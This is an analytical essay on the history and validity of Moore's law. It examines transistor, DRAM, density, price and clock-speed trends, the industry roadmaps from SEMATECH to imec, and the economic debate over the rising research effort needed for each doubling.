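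Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT collected data on 102 Nvidia datacentre GPUs from 2007 to 2025 and fitted exponential trends to their performance. The peak number of calculations per second doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit numbers and every 1.67 years for 32-bit numbers. For 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations often need, it doubled every 2.05 to 3.79 years, depending on the type of GPU. By Nvidia's figures, the number of transistors per GPU rose from 681 million to 208 billion over the same period, doubling every 2.2 years. 16-bit performance grew much faster than transistor counts mainly because Nvidia added circuits that specialise in the matrix multiplications AI needs.

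These performance figures don't show that the original law held, though people often quote figures like them as if they did. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise one example, "Huang's law", for comparing older Nvidia chips running 16-bit arithmetic with newer ones using numbers as short as 4 bits. Halving the length of a number usually doubles the speed, so part of the apparent progress comes from using shorter numbers. They estimate that Huang's law gives nearly twice the true rate of improvement.

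### Memory chips and the problem of dates

In the 1980s and 1990s, people mostly judged the law by dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the standard working memory of computers. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, describes it as the law's barometer. The first DRAM chip, in 1970, stored 1,024 bits. A new generation typically arrived every three years with four times the capacity, which is a doubling every 18 months. The 18-month figure was therefore about right for memory, and it could have come from there instead of from House's calculation about computer performance.

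How closely chips followed Moore's law depends on which date is assigned to each chip. Ilkka Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), notes that a typical chip stays in production for about a decade. Manufacturers were offering 16-kilobit DRAM in 1976, but based on the volumes shipped, one could argue for dating it to 1983. Choosing freely between such dates can make almost any curve look straight. The 1-gigabit DRAM first appeared as a sample in 1999, and the industry expected volume production in 2003. The twenty doublings since 1970 therefore took an average of either 17 or 20 months each, depending on which date is used.

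Growth in DRAM chip capacity then slowed sharply. Samsung announced a 32-gigabit chip in 2023, five doublings after the 1-gigabit one. Each doubling took between four and five years, so DRAM fell behind the trend about two decades before GPUs did.

### Density

The 4004 measured about 12 square millimetres, and the H100, the last of Nvidia's top GPUs to use a single die, measures 814. The number of transistors doubled 25 times between them, in 51 years. Higher density accounted for 19 of these doublings and larger area for the other 6, so density alone doubled only about every 2.7 years. The two-year pace always relied partly on bigger chips, and dies stopped growing when they reached the largest size that lithography machines could print.

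Nvidia's GPUs show a similar trend over a shorter time. Density rose from 1.4 million transistors per square millimetre in 2007 to 26 million in 2017 and 98 million in 2022. The doubling time was about 2.4 years in the first interval and 2.6 in the second, so growth slowed gradually. Progress was much slower between 2022 and 2024 because Nvidia stayed with a variant of the same manufacturing process.

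Memory density grew faster while its trend lasted. Mollick plotted the density of 43 DRAM chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that it doubled about every 26 months. He also gives the growth as 31% a year, but at that rate doubling takes 31 months. He probably quoted the exponent of his fitted curve, 0.31, which corresponds to growth of 36% a year. The time trend accounted for 76% of the variation between chips, a respectable fit but looser than the law's reputation suggests.

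### How node names parted from physical sizes

The process node names in chip makers' announcements give a much more flattering impression of density than the measurements do. The names once referred to roughly the width of the smallest lines on the chip. Flamm explains that each new generation of printing equipment typically reduced the smallest features by 30%. Multiplying both length and width by 0.7 halves the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so each node doubled density. The sequence of 90, 65, 45, 32 and 22 nm comes from repeatedly multiplying by about 0.7.

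The connection between a generation's name and its physical dimensions weakened in the late 1990s. Manufacturers began to shorten the transistor's gate, the part that switches it on and off, faster than they narrowed the wiring, so one number could no longer describe both. Around the 22 nm generation, they started to build transistors with an upright fin, which work better without being proportionally smaller. Marketing departments kept multiplying the number in the name by 0.7, which led to 14, 10, 7, 5, 3 and 2 nm. Some names are no longer written as lengths. Del Sozzo and colleagues mention "4NP", a process that TSMC tailored to Nvidia.

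The GPU figures show how poorly process names now match physical dimensions. Nvidia's V100 uses a "12 nm" process and the H100 a "4 nm" one. If these were real lengths, density would have increased ninefold, but it increased 3.8-fold. For the newest nodes, the 2021 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry forecast, puts neighbouring gates 48 nm apart and the closest wires 24 nm apart at "3 nm", and 45 and 20 nm apart at "2 nm". The area of one gate and one wire then shrinks from 1,152 to 900 square nanometres, which allows about 28% more transistors in the same space, although the names imply 125% more.

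### Cost per transistor

Flamm proposed an economist's version of Moore's law. If a new node arrives every three years, halves the area of a component and leaves the cost of processing a given area of working silicon unchanged, the cost per component falls by 21% a year. He thought constant processing cost was a fair assumption for his period. By one estimate, the cost per square centimetre of wafer rose by 5.5% a year from 1983 to 1998, but yields also rose. He then compared the 21% with measured prices, adjusted for changes in chip quality.

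| Period | DRAM: yearly price fall | Time to halve | Microprocessors: yearly price fall | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1985 | 40.4% | 16 months | 37.5% | 18 months |
| 1985–1994 | 19.9% | 37 months | 26.7% | 27 months |
| Early 1990s to late 1995 | 11.9% | 5.5 years | 47.0% (Intel only) | 13 months |
| Late 1995 to late 1990s | 64.0% | 8 months | 61.6% (Intel only) | 9 months |

Prices mostly fell faster than Flamm's rule predicts. He suspected the gap came from his assumption that each new generation of chips would be twice as large as the last. If designers fit four times as many components into less than twice the area, each component gets even cheaper. In the decade after Moore had predicted a slowdown, prices still fell about as fast as the 37% a year that his 1965 article had implied for the late 1960s. The slowdown in prices came ten years later.

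The table also shows that prices never fell at a steady rate. The time DRAM prices took to halve ranged from 8 months to 5.5 years. Even the long-run averages reflect transistors only loosely, because buyers pay for a microprocessor's speed and features, and prices include whatever profit the market allows. Flamm did not expect the very rapid declines of the late 1990s to last.

Evidence on transistor costs is thin for recent nodes because chip makers keep their wafer prices and yields confidential. If "2 nm" fits 28% more transistors on a wafer than "3 nm", as the expected dimensions suggest, then transistors get cheaper only if a good wafer costs less than 28% more. Under Flamm's older pattern of a full doubling per node, a wafer could have cost nearly twice as much and transistors would still have become cheaper.

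GPU prices offer another rough check. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the launch prices of Nvidia's best GPUs rose by 22.7% a year from 2007 to 2025, doubling every 3.4 years. Transistors per GPU doubled every 2.2 years, so the price per transistor still fell, but only by about 11% a year, halving in roughly six years. That is much slower than the declines of the 1970s. These prices cover complete products, including expensive memory and Nvidia's large profits, so the manufacturing cost per transistor may have fallen faster.

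Memory prices rose in 2026 as AI data centres bought so many memory chips that other buyers ran short. In *Memory Mania*, the research firm SemiAnalysis (2026) described the shortage as a once-in-four-decades event.

The 2026 prices don't show that technical progress in memory has ended, because a shortage raises the market price without making chips harder to manufacture. DRAM prices also almost stopped falling in the early 1990s, and then collapsed. At that time, though, the number of bits per chip was still quadrupling about every three years. Technical progress is much slower now, so it gives memory makers less help in bringing prices down again.

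### Clock speed and performance

Clock speed has the clearest break of all these series. The 4004 ran at up to 740 kHz, and Intel's fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz in 2004, a doubling every 2.7 years. Twenty years later, AMD's fastest Zen 5 processor runs at 5.7 GHz, a pace of one doubling in about 34 years. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) puts the practical limit at around 4 GHz and connects it with Intel's decision in 2004 to cancel two planned processors, Tejas and Jayhawk. Dennard scaling was ending, and faster chips would have run too hot. Manufacturers used the additional transistors for more processor cores instead, as *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* (2024) describes.

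Clock speeds rose less smoothly before 2004 than the two endpoints suggest. In Tuomi's data on desktop computers sold in the United States, average clock speeds increased about fourfold in the decade to 1986, somewhat less than tenfold from then until 1995, and very rapidly after that. He concluded that clock speeds rose too slowly in the 1980s for anyone to get the 18-month figure by combining them with transistor counts.

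This seems to be a mistake. A fourfold rise in ten years is a doubling every 60 months. If performance were proportional to transistors times clock speed, and transistors doubled every 24 months, performance would double every 1/(1/24 + 1/60) months, or about 17. House could have arrived at 18 months this way. But performance was not proportional to that product. Tuomi found that the instructions per second of Intel's processors took somewhat more than three years to double, and that they did not rise for about three and a half years after 1982.

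Mollick also fitted a trend to instructions per second, and found growth of 30% a year with a fit of 97%. His result differs from Tuomi's partly because Tuomi included the many slower, cheaper versions of each processor that Intel sold. Mollick's fit improved further when he removed two economy models. A law about the best available chip may hold even if most chips perform well below that level, but anyone testing it has to decide in advance to count only the best chips.

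### One law or a series of laws

Mollick thinks this decision kept changing. He divides the industry's history into stages by how many components fit on a chip: fewer than a hundred until about 1965, up to 100,000 until the late 1970s, and more after that. Moore published his three main papers on the subject in 1965, 1975 and 1995, each around a change of stage, and his argument was somewhat different each time. In 1965 he argued from cost. By 1975 nobody needed persuading that chips were cheaper, and he wrote about engineering limits. In 1995 he used data only from DRAM and processors.

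DRAM suited the law well because a memory chip repeats one simple cell many thousands of times, so designers could use the finest available lines without much extra work. By the early 1980s, writers were describing the law as a rule about DRAM. Processors have less regular designs and would have fallen below the DRAM curve, so when they became more important, people plotted them separately, by total transistors or by speed. Moore had said only that the doubling time might be about two years, so any nearby rate would have fit. In Mollick's view, the actual doubling time of 26 months became "Moore's law" after the fact.

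The 1975 revision is his best example of how the law lasted despite errors in its forecasts. Moore's forecast was too high from the start because charge-coupled memories failed. But he had announced a slower rate before anyone could see it in the data, and readers soon cared more about the correct slope than the wrong level.

Tuomi is harsher about the same paper. The charge-coupled memory that Moore used as his final data point stored 16,384 bits. Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components, then calculated as if it had about 64,000, the number he had predicted in 1965. With 16,384 components, the factor left over for cleverness in his explanation is 26 instead of 100. Tuomi adds that Intel withdrew the memory after a few months and did not introduce a 64-kilobit chip until 1979.

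These numbers support a milder criticism than Tuomi's tone suggests. Moore's 1965 trend line gives 64 components for 1965. If the best chip of 1975 had 16,384, the number doubled eight times in ten years, or once every 15 months, instead of the ten times he predicted. His prediction of 65,000 components by 1975 did not come true on time, but a forecast that is off by a factor of four after 256-fold growth is still a good one.

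Moore later gave a different account of the 1960s and 1970s, in a 1979 paper that Tuomi quotes. He blamed the difficulty of designing products that could use so many components, and of getting enough connecting wires out of the package. The industry had avoided these problems, rather than solving them, by selling calculators and memory chips. In the same paper he called the famous curve a "limit", and most of the Intel chips he plotted from 1977 and 1978 had between a tenth and a thousandth of the components it allowed, so the curve is a poor guide to the typical chip.

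Since Mollick wrote in 2006, the series has arguably changed twice more. The chips that stay close to the two-year line are now GPUs instead of CPUs or memory, and since 2023 they have needed several dies to do so. Both changes are defensible, because GPUs are the most complex mass-produced chips and buyers use multi-die GPUs as single devices. But someone who had committed in 2000 to tracking one type of chip would report a very different record.

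### Did the law ever fit?

Tuomi claimed that the law "never was valid". He fitted separate trends to the transistor counts of all Intel's microprocessors up to about 1999. The doubling time was 22 months in the first decade, 33 months from the 80386 on, and 54 months for the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. If the law requires a constant doubling time, this is strong evidence against it.

Yet the two-year version fits Tuomi's own figures well over the whole period. Doubling every two years from his starting point of 2,250 transistors in 1971 gives 52 million in 2000, when Intel's Pentium 4 had 42 million, an error of about 20% after 29 years. The 18-month version would have given about 1.5 billion, 35 times too many. Tuomi was right that the 18-month version, the most popular one, was badly wrong, but he rejected the two-year version from 1975 too easily.

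His data also show that a temporary shortfall can mislead. In 1997 the Pentium II had 7.5 million transistors, about 40% of the number on the two-year line, but three years later the Pentium 4 was back at 80%. Much of the recovery came from moving cache, a small and fast memory, onto the processor's die. In June 1998 Intel released a Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors, and a couple of months later it released a version with built-in cache that had 19 million. The Pentium II's cache had been on separate chips in the same package, and nobody counted their transistors. If analysts had counted whole packages then, as they do for GPUs today, the slowdown would have looked smaller.

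A single Nvidia die in 2026 is about as far below the trend line as the Pentium II was, at 38%. That similarity is a reason not to declare the trend over because of one bad year. But the Pentium II's cache already existed and could be moved onto the die. Nvidia's dies have fallen further behind the line with each generation since 2020, and they cannot get any larger.

Later events supported Tuomi on desktop processors. Doubling every two years from the Pentium 4 would give a processor 172 billion transistors by 2024. AMD's top desktop model that year had about 17 billion on its two processor dies, which is a tenth of the prediction and amounts to a doubling every 2.8 years. The same calculation gives 15 billion for 2017, when Nvidia's V100 GPU had 21 billion. Whether the two-year rule held after 2000 therefore depends on whether the comparison can switch from desktop processors to GPUs.

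Tuomi's case is strongest against the versions of Moore's law about performance and price. Studies available around 1990 found that computer prices, adjusted for quality, fell by 20 to 30% a year. He converted this into a halving every 45 or 32 months, but he seems to have used the formula for growth instead of decline. A price that falls by 20% a year halves in 37 months, and one that falls by 30% halves in 23. These times are closer to the 18 months in the claim he was attacking, but still longer. Estimates for the late 1990s ranged from price increases to yearly falls of more than 30%, depending on the statistical method.

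Tuomi also collected examples of people who repeated the law without checking it against their own numbers. The industry's 2001 roadmap defined it as a doubling every 18 months but used a doubling time of three years in its near-term processor forecasts. An article in *Physics Today* stated in a caption that transistor counts rise fourfold every three years, but the graph above it showed them doubling about every 26 months. Our World in Data was more accurate in 2023 when it wrote that counts had doubled approximately every two years for over 50 years, if this refers to the most complex chips.

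The following table gives the dates for each version. The entries for the 2020s depend on only a few products, so the next one or two products could change their doubling times.

| Version | How well it held | When it slowed |
|---|---|---|
| Components on the most complex chip, doubling yearly | About every 13 to 15 months from 1965 to 1975, with few chips near the limit before 1969 | Mid-1970s |
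| Bits per DRAM chip, doubling every 18 months | Every 17 to 20 months from 1970 to about 2000 | Early 2000s, to four or five years |
| Transistors on the largest mass-produced die, doubling every two years | Close to the line from 1971 to 2020, with slow periods such as the mid-1990s | After 2020, to three or four years |
| Transistors per GPU, counting joined dies, doubling every two years | Close to the line until 2024 | 23% below the line in 2026 |
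| Density of processors and GPUs | Every 2.7 years from 1971 to 2022, so never at the two-year pace | Gradually, from the 2010s |
| Price per transistor or per unit of quality | Halved every 16 to 37 months from 1975 to 1994, then erratically | Roughly six years for top GPUs since 2007; memory prices rose in 2026 |
| Clock speed | Doubled every 2.7 years from 1971 to 2004 | 2004, to about 34 years |

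## Company records and testimony: how chip makers used the law to plan

Moore's 1965 forecast began as a sales argument aimed at Fairchild's customers. A customer who believed it would design products around chips that nobody could buy yet, and Fairchild would have an order waiting when it could make them. So belief in the forecast could slightly help make it come true, well before anyone called it a law. If Lécuyer is right that Moore and his associates promoted the law among other companies, they were partly responsible for its fame.

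Promoting a forecast does not guarantee that companies will act on it. Most people who credited the law with driving the industry did so in the 1990s or later, when it was already famous.

### What insiders said

*The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"* (Schaller, 1996), a graduate course paper, collects many of these statements. Moore said in 1996 that once something like his law gets established, "it becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". He gave two reasons. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body of American chip makers, published a roadmap with a new generation of chips every three years, and every company knew that it would fall behind if it left that curve. Schaller quotes an industry watcher who turned the second reason into a rule of thumb that in 18 months your competitors will offer twice the processing power you have today.

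Carver Mead, who named the law, put more weight on belief. He said the law "is really about people's belief system" and that Moore's observation "gave us permission to believe that it would keep going". But by his own account, he and others then calculated how far transistors could shrink, and the results gave more people permission to believe. Their first full analysis appeared in 1972. Physics therefore supported the belief, which would presumably have spread less if the calculations had shown little room for transistors to shrink.

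Buyers had expectations too. Schaller sees a plausible feedback loop in the growth of software, in which programmers wrote for the bigger memories they expected, and the bulky programs gave people a reason to buy the next chip. Nathan Myhrvold, who ran advanced technology at Microsoft, counted the lines of code in successive versions of its programs and concluded that software had grown even faster than Moore's law, but his numbers don't support this. Microsoft's Basic grew from 4,000 lines in 1975 to about half a million twenty years later, doubling every 2.9 years. Word grew from 27,000 lines in 1982 to about 2 million by the mid-1990s, with each doubling taking a little over two years.

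Later insiders described the law similarly. William Holt, who ran manufacturing at Intel, called it the industry's "guiding principle" for 50 years (Holt 2016, in *Moore's Law*). Marc Heyns, a researcher at the Belgian chip research institute imec, recalled in *7 fellows & 7 thoughts about Moore's Law* that it "dictated" the path to smaller transistors. Scholars have built theories on such remarks. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that a steady path of technical change is an institution, which lasts because people have an interest in it continuing and believe it will. The historian Cyrus Mody took a similar view in *The Long Arm of Moore's Law* (2017), pointing to the money, people and organisations that the industry committed to keeping the law going.

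The testimony is good evidence that companies planned around the law, but much weaker evidence that they would have moved at a different pace without it, because nobody in the industry saw that alternative. People may also credit the law for decisions they would have made for profit anyway. Moore said in 1995 that by making things smaller, "everything gets better simultaneously", with chips becoming faster, more reliable and cheaper while using less power. Those benefits gave companies reason to shrink their transistors with or without the law. Tuomi denied that the law had driven the industry at all.

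Answering him would require examples of companies that spent more than they wanted to because of the schedule. Flamm comes close to providing one when he suggests that through the 1980s companies kept to the law's timetable, although it probably wasn't the most profitable one, because each expected all its rivals to keep to it. His example is DRAM, where everyone came to accept a new generation every three years. He offers this as an interpretation and does not support it with budgets or board minutes.

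### How a roadmap coordinates separate companies

To shrink its transistors, a chip maker needs a lithography machine that prints finer lines, a light-sensitive coating that works with that machine, instruments that find smaller defects, and software for designing larger circuits. Other companies make most of these, and each has to start work years before it can sell anything. According to Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036*, the leading chip makers buy much of their equipment from the same few suppliers, and research can start a decade before use.

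A supplier that finishes early has spent money on a product that nobody can use yet, and one that finishes late holds up everyone else. Suppose a new generation needs eight separate technologies, and each has a 90% chance of being ready on time. If the chances are independent, there is only a 43% chance that all eight will be ready. If agreeing on a date and telling each other about problems early raises each chance to 98%, the chance for all eight rises to 85%, and the industry moves faster even if its engineers are no more skilled than before.

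In *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping*, Garcia (1997) writes that companies planning a roadmap together have to agree on common performance targets, the technologies that might meet them, milestones for each technology, and a shared path for research. In *International Technology Roadmaps*, Spencer and Seidel (2004) describe how American chip makers did this in 1992 at a workshop chaired by Moore. Spencer and Seidel both took part, and Spencer ran SEMATECH, the industry's research consortium.

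The planners first assumed that the smallest feature on a chip would shrink from 500 nm in 1992 to 350 nm in 1995, 250 nm in 1998, and so on every three years until it reached 100 nm in 2007. They then set other targets for each date, such as the number of memory bits per chip, the size of the chip and the cost of processing a square centimetre of wafer.

Eleven working groups, each covering a subject such as lithography, wiring or packaging, then worked out what their technology would have to achieve by each date. They circulated drafts, and in November 1992 about 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Texas for three days. A change in one area often affected another, so the lithography group had to talk to the wiring and materials groups. The groups alternated between joint and separate sessions until they agreed or took the dispute to an open debate.

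The planners also aimed to process wafers for $3.80 per square centimetre in 1998, and they allotted 35% of that to lithography. A company that made lithography machines could therefore work out in 1992 that its customers would want to print 250 nm features six years later for about $1.33 per square centimetre. It also knew that the makers of coatings and measuring instruments were working toward the same year. Where no group could see a solution, the roadmap marked a gap that companies and government could pay researchers to fill.

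When almost 300 people met to renew the roadmap in 1994, many experts doubted that the industry could keep quadrupling chip complexity every three years until 2010. Spencer and Seidel report that the experts could not agree on how much it would slow down, so the coordinating committee kept Moore's law as its assumption. This specific decision is better evidence of the law's influence than general remarks about belief in it. The law was the one number that people with different expectations could all accept, and a less famous trend might not have served this purpose.

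### From three years to two

The best argument that planning set the pace of Moore's law comes from the 1990s, when the interval between process nodes fell from about three years to two. If each node halves the area of a transistor, that change raises the growth in density from 26% to 41% a year.

The SEMATECH consortium grew out of American fears of Japan. In the late 1970s the Japanese government and chip makers ran joint research projects that most observers thought greatly improved Japanese manufacturing. In 1987 a Pentagon advisory board warned that the decline of American chip makers threatened national security. The Defense Department then agreed to pay half of SEMATECH's budget of $200 million a year. The consortium admitted only American companies, and in 1988 it turned away the Japanese chip maker NEC, although NEC had a factory in the United States.

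According to Flamm (2009), *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, SEMATECH changed direction several times before Spencer became its head in 1992 and gave it a new long-range strategy. The strategy was meant to cut the time between nodes at member companies from three years to two, and the roadmap was central to it. The 1994 roadmap still spaced nodes three years apart, but 250 nm chips arrived a year early. The 1997 edition used two-year steps for the next nodes.

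The idea of going faster was older than SEMATECH's new strategy. In April 1991, nearly 100 experts met at a workshop called MicroTech 2000 to ask whether the industry could reach 120 nm by 2000, about one generation ahead of forecasts at the time. The table compares the workshop's dates with those in the 1994 roadmap and the actual dates.

| Smallest feature | MicroTech 2000 target, set in 1991 | Date in the 1994 roadmap | Year it arrived |
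|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | 1996 | 1998 | 1997 |
| 180 nm | 1998 | 2001 | 1999 |
| 130 nm (120 nm in the 1991 plan) | 2000 | 2004 | 2001 |

The industry stayed one year behind the 1991 targets, while its lead over the 1994 roadmap grew from one year to three. So the official forecast, which hundreds of experts had worked on, was wrong about the pace almost at once. Moore was wrong too. In 1996, the year he called the law self-fulfilling, he expected three more generations, each taking three years.

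This counts against the claim that the published roadmap set the pace. If companies had only matched the forecast, the 180 nm node would have come in 2001. The two-year interval entered the roadmap only after the industry had begun to keep it. SEMATECH's 1992 strategy came before the change and may have caused it, but that strategy was an effort by particular companies to beat the expected pace. The companies responded more like firms that try to outdo any forecast than like firms that adopt it.

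The 1994 planners were too optimistic about memory, however. They scheduled the first 64-gigabit DRAM for 2010, but Samsung announced a chip with half that capacity in 2023. The planners had given memory makers the same kind of shared target as the rest of the industry, but having the target did not help them meet it.

### Could something else have shortened the interval?

Flamm thought it "far from clear" that SEMATECH and the roadmap had caused the whole change. Korean companies had become major producers by the mid-1990s, Taiwanese companies were catching up, and introducing nodes more quickly was a natural response to new rivals. But competition alone does not fully explain the change. American chip makers had faced fierce Japanese competition since the late 1970s, which Mollick credits with holding companies to a real pace of improvement, yet nodes stayed about three years apart through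 the 1980s. Either the new rivals put much more pressure on the industry than the Japanese had, or something besides competition must have changed.

Growing sales may explain why the technology sped up. Worldwide chip sales grew by more than 25% in both 1993 and 1994, helped by demand for personal computers. According to Spencer and Seidel, people in the industry generally agreed after the 1991 workshop that they could speed up the technology, but they questioned whether it would pay. A boom would have given them a financial reason to speed up even without a plan.

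Easier engineering may also have helped. In 1987 and 1988 SEMATECH's planners listed X-rays among the options for printing 350 nm features. They did not foresee that manufacturers could print features that small with an existing method, which used ultraviolet light from mercury lamps. The industry decided to do so only in 1994. By staying with ultraviolet light, chip makers avoided a difficult change of technology just before the interval shortened. But the engineers of the time did not describe their work as getting easier. Schaller quotes two industry analysts who called the route to the chips of 1996 "a harrowing obstacle course" whose barriers kept growing.

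Prices don't settle the matter either. Flamm compared quality-adjusted prices before and after 1995 and found faster declines for nearly every kind of semiconductor. Memory prices fell by 8% a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 48% a year from 1995 to 1999. But prices also fell faster for power transistors, which are single components for handling large currents, going from a decline of about 1% a year to 10%. Finer lines do little for such parts, so other causes, such as competition or weaker demand, were probably lowering prices across the industry. Flamm attributes about half of the late-1990s decline in microprocessor prices to cheaper manufacturing, and between a sixth and a third of that half, or 8 to 17% of the whole decline, to the shorter interval.

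Comparing SEMATECH's members with companies outside it would better show whether the consortium deserves most of the credit for the speedup, but no unaffected group remained for comparison. Outsiders could buy the same machines from the same suppliers, so the benefits of American planning would soon have reached Korea and Japan. By 1995 SEMATECH was also working with foreign companies on equipment for larger wafers.

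The two witnesses who know most about this period also had a stake in it. Spencer led the consortium, and Flamm had been one of the officials who devised the policy of opening it to foreign companies. Despite his stake, Flamm cautions that it may be impossible to separate the effects of coordination from those of announcing a faster target, because suppliers have a reason to believe in the target and prepare for it when a large group of chip makers publicly adopts it.

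### Why nobody slowed down

Once the industry was introducing a new node every two years, many people in it wanted to return to a slower cycle. New factories and research were expensive, and companies would have had longer to earn back the cost. The 1999 roadmap scheduled a return to a longer interval, but companies introduced the 130 nm node in 2001, two years after 180 nm. Later editions pushed the return to a three-year cycle further into the future, and up to 2009, when Flamm wrote, companies had mostly ignored the calls for it. His explanation is that a company that slows down gains no advantage over its rivals if they slow down too, and may lose heavily if they don't.

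An invented example shows when expectations matter in such a race. Two chip makers each choose between two-year and three-year nodes. Each earns $10 billion if both take three years, but $8 billion if both take two, because they replace their equipment more often. A company that takes three years while its rival takes two earns $3 billion.

The result depends on what the faster company earns when its rival is slow. If it earns $12 billion, a two-year pace is better for each company whatever the other does, and no forecast can keep them at three. But it might earn only $9 billion, because its suppliers aren't ready and it has to pay extra for rushed equipment. Then each company does best to match the pace it expects from the other, whether that is two years or three. Shared expectations determine the speed only in this second case.

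The failed attempts to slow down fit the first case better, because companies went faster even after industry planners published forecasts of a slower pace. The second case remains possible, because a company might need much stronger assurance than a roadmap forecast before it trusted its rivals to slow down. In either case, the roadmap may have helped mainly by getting suppliers ready earlier, which makes it less expensive for a company to move first. That turns the second case into the first, and competition then pushes everyone to the faster pace. If so, the roadmap would have sped up the industry even though its dates were wrong.

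### The international roadmap and its successors

After 1997 the American roadmap became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, with industry associations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan as partners. Flamm knew of no other global high-technology industry in which all the major producers met to coordinate the direction and pace of new manufacturing methods in such detail. In most industries, competitors who agreed on a timetable would risk prosecution, but a US law of 1984 made the meetings possible by giving registered research consortia a partial exemption from antitrust rules. Flamm also worried that companies able to plan a faster pace together could try to slow it in the same way.

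The 2015 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, published in 2016, was the last. Its forecasters expected that by 2021 manufacturers would no longer find it worthwhile to shrink transistors and would instead raise density by stacking them in layers (Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years*, 2016). This was too pessimistic, or at least too early. Chip makers kept paying for finer processes after 2021, so the forecast was not self-fulfilling. The engineering association IEEE continued the work as the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems.

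The density of Nvidia's GPUs grew almost as fast from 2017 to 2022, after the old roadmap ended, as it had in the decade before. This is only weak evidence that the pace did not depend on the roadmap, because the industry kept coordinating through the IEEE's roadmap, common suppliers and imec, which Semiconductor Engineering has called "a sort of Switzerland of the industry". All the major chip companies do early research with imec, and more than 500 of their engineers have worked at its site.

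imec presented its newest roadmap in May 2026. The newsletter guide *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) explains the two lengths that matter in it. Designers assemble most of a processor from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logical operation. The distance between neighbouring transistor gates largely determines a cell's width. Its height depends on how many parallel wires have to fit across it, which is six at the "2 nm" node. By about 2030 the gates can hardly move any closer together, so imec plans to reduce the height instead. The most important step is to stack the two types of transistor in a cell on top of each other, which would bring the number of wires down to three.

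This table combines dimensions from this guide with dates and dimensions from TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026). The A stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre, so A14 is the "1.4 nm" node, which follows "2 nm". The last column is calculated from the area of a cell one gate spacing wide.

| Node | Expected year | Gate spacing | Cell height | Density compared with 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
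| "2 nm" | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 |

Even if imec's partners meet every target, cell density will take about seven years to double. If the node names were real measurements, shrinking from 2 nm to 0.3 nm would increase density 44-fold, far more than planned. Nodes also arrive less often on the roadmap. imec expects A10 in about 2030 and A2, its last node, in about 2041, so the four steps between them take nearly three years each. Chips may gain transistors faster than cell density rises, because imec also wants to stack whole layers of circuits in one package.

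The journalist Shilov (2026) writes in the headline of *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* that imec "redefines Moore's Law" around the size of cells, whereas imec itself, in *Is Moore's law dead?*, describes the law as "evolving". The change is less drastic than the headline suggests, because cell height always affected density but mattered less while gates were still moving closer together. Still, the change makes it easier to keep speaking of Moore's law while the original quantity grows much more slowly.

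imec also moves its dates. In an earlier roadmap, which Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* covered, it expected A7 around 2030. The 2026 edition has the preceding node, A10, in that year and A7 some time later. Here the engineering changed the plan, and publishing the earlier date was not enough to make companies meet it. Such revisions also make roadmaps look more accurate than they are, because people usually compare a new chip with the latest edition and forget the date in the first one.

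## Economic studies: what it cost to keep the pace

Chip makers kept transistor counts doubling by putting more and more research into each doubling. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates that a doubling took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. A graph of transistor counts doesn't show this increase, so a forecaster who extends the trend is also assuming that research budgets will keep growing.

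### How the economists measured effort

Bloom and his three co-authors define research productivity as the yearly growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. They use a constant growth rate of 35%, continuously compounded, which is equivalent to 41% a year, or a doubling every two years. To estimate the number of researchers, they add up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers and divide the total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. A company that spends $100 million on research when that income is $50,000 counts as 2,000 researchers, even if half the money goes to equipment.

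If research effort in 1971 is set to 1, each unit of effort produced 35% annual growth in transistor counts that year and 35%/18, or 1.9%, in 2014. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. Had it stayed constant, 18 times the effort would have made transistor counts double every six weeks. At 2014 productivity, the amount of research done in 1971 would have taken 36 years to double them.

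Bloom and colleagues assumed the growth rate in this calculation, based on the nearly straight line in Wikipedia's graph of processor transistor counts. They sometimes call the quantity "density", although counts also rose because chips got bigger. The distinction doesn't affect the factor of 18 as long as the growth rate stayed constant, and any slowdown would make the fall in productivity larger.

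The estimated rise in research effort depends much more on whose research is counted. Semiconductors accounted for 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% in 2010. Weighting each company's spending by this share gives an 8-fold rise in effort, while a broader measure gives 26-fold. Intel's own weighted effort rose 347-fold, but it was a young company in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research, so that figure mostly reflects the company's growth. Researchers may also duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number would produce less than twice as many ideas. Allowing for this in one plausible way reduces the fall in productivity from 18-fold to about 9-fold.

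### Objections to the estimate

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that the result depends on how an idea is defined. Research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, because chips gained over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly objects that, after 25 doublings, the next one takes a chip from 32 million to 64 million times its original density, and it would be odd if that took no more work than the first doubling.

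Bloom and his co-authors replied that ideas have no natural unit, and that they had asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. This is the right question for Moore's law, because the law is about percentage growth.

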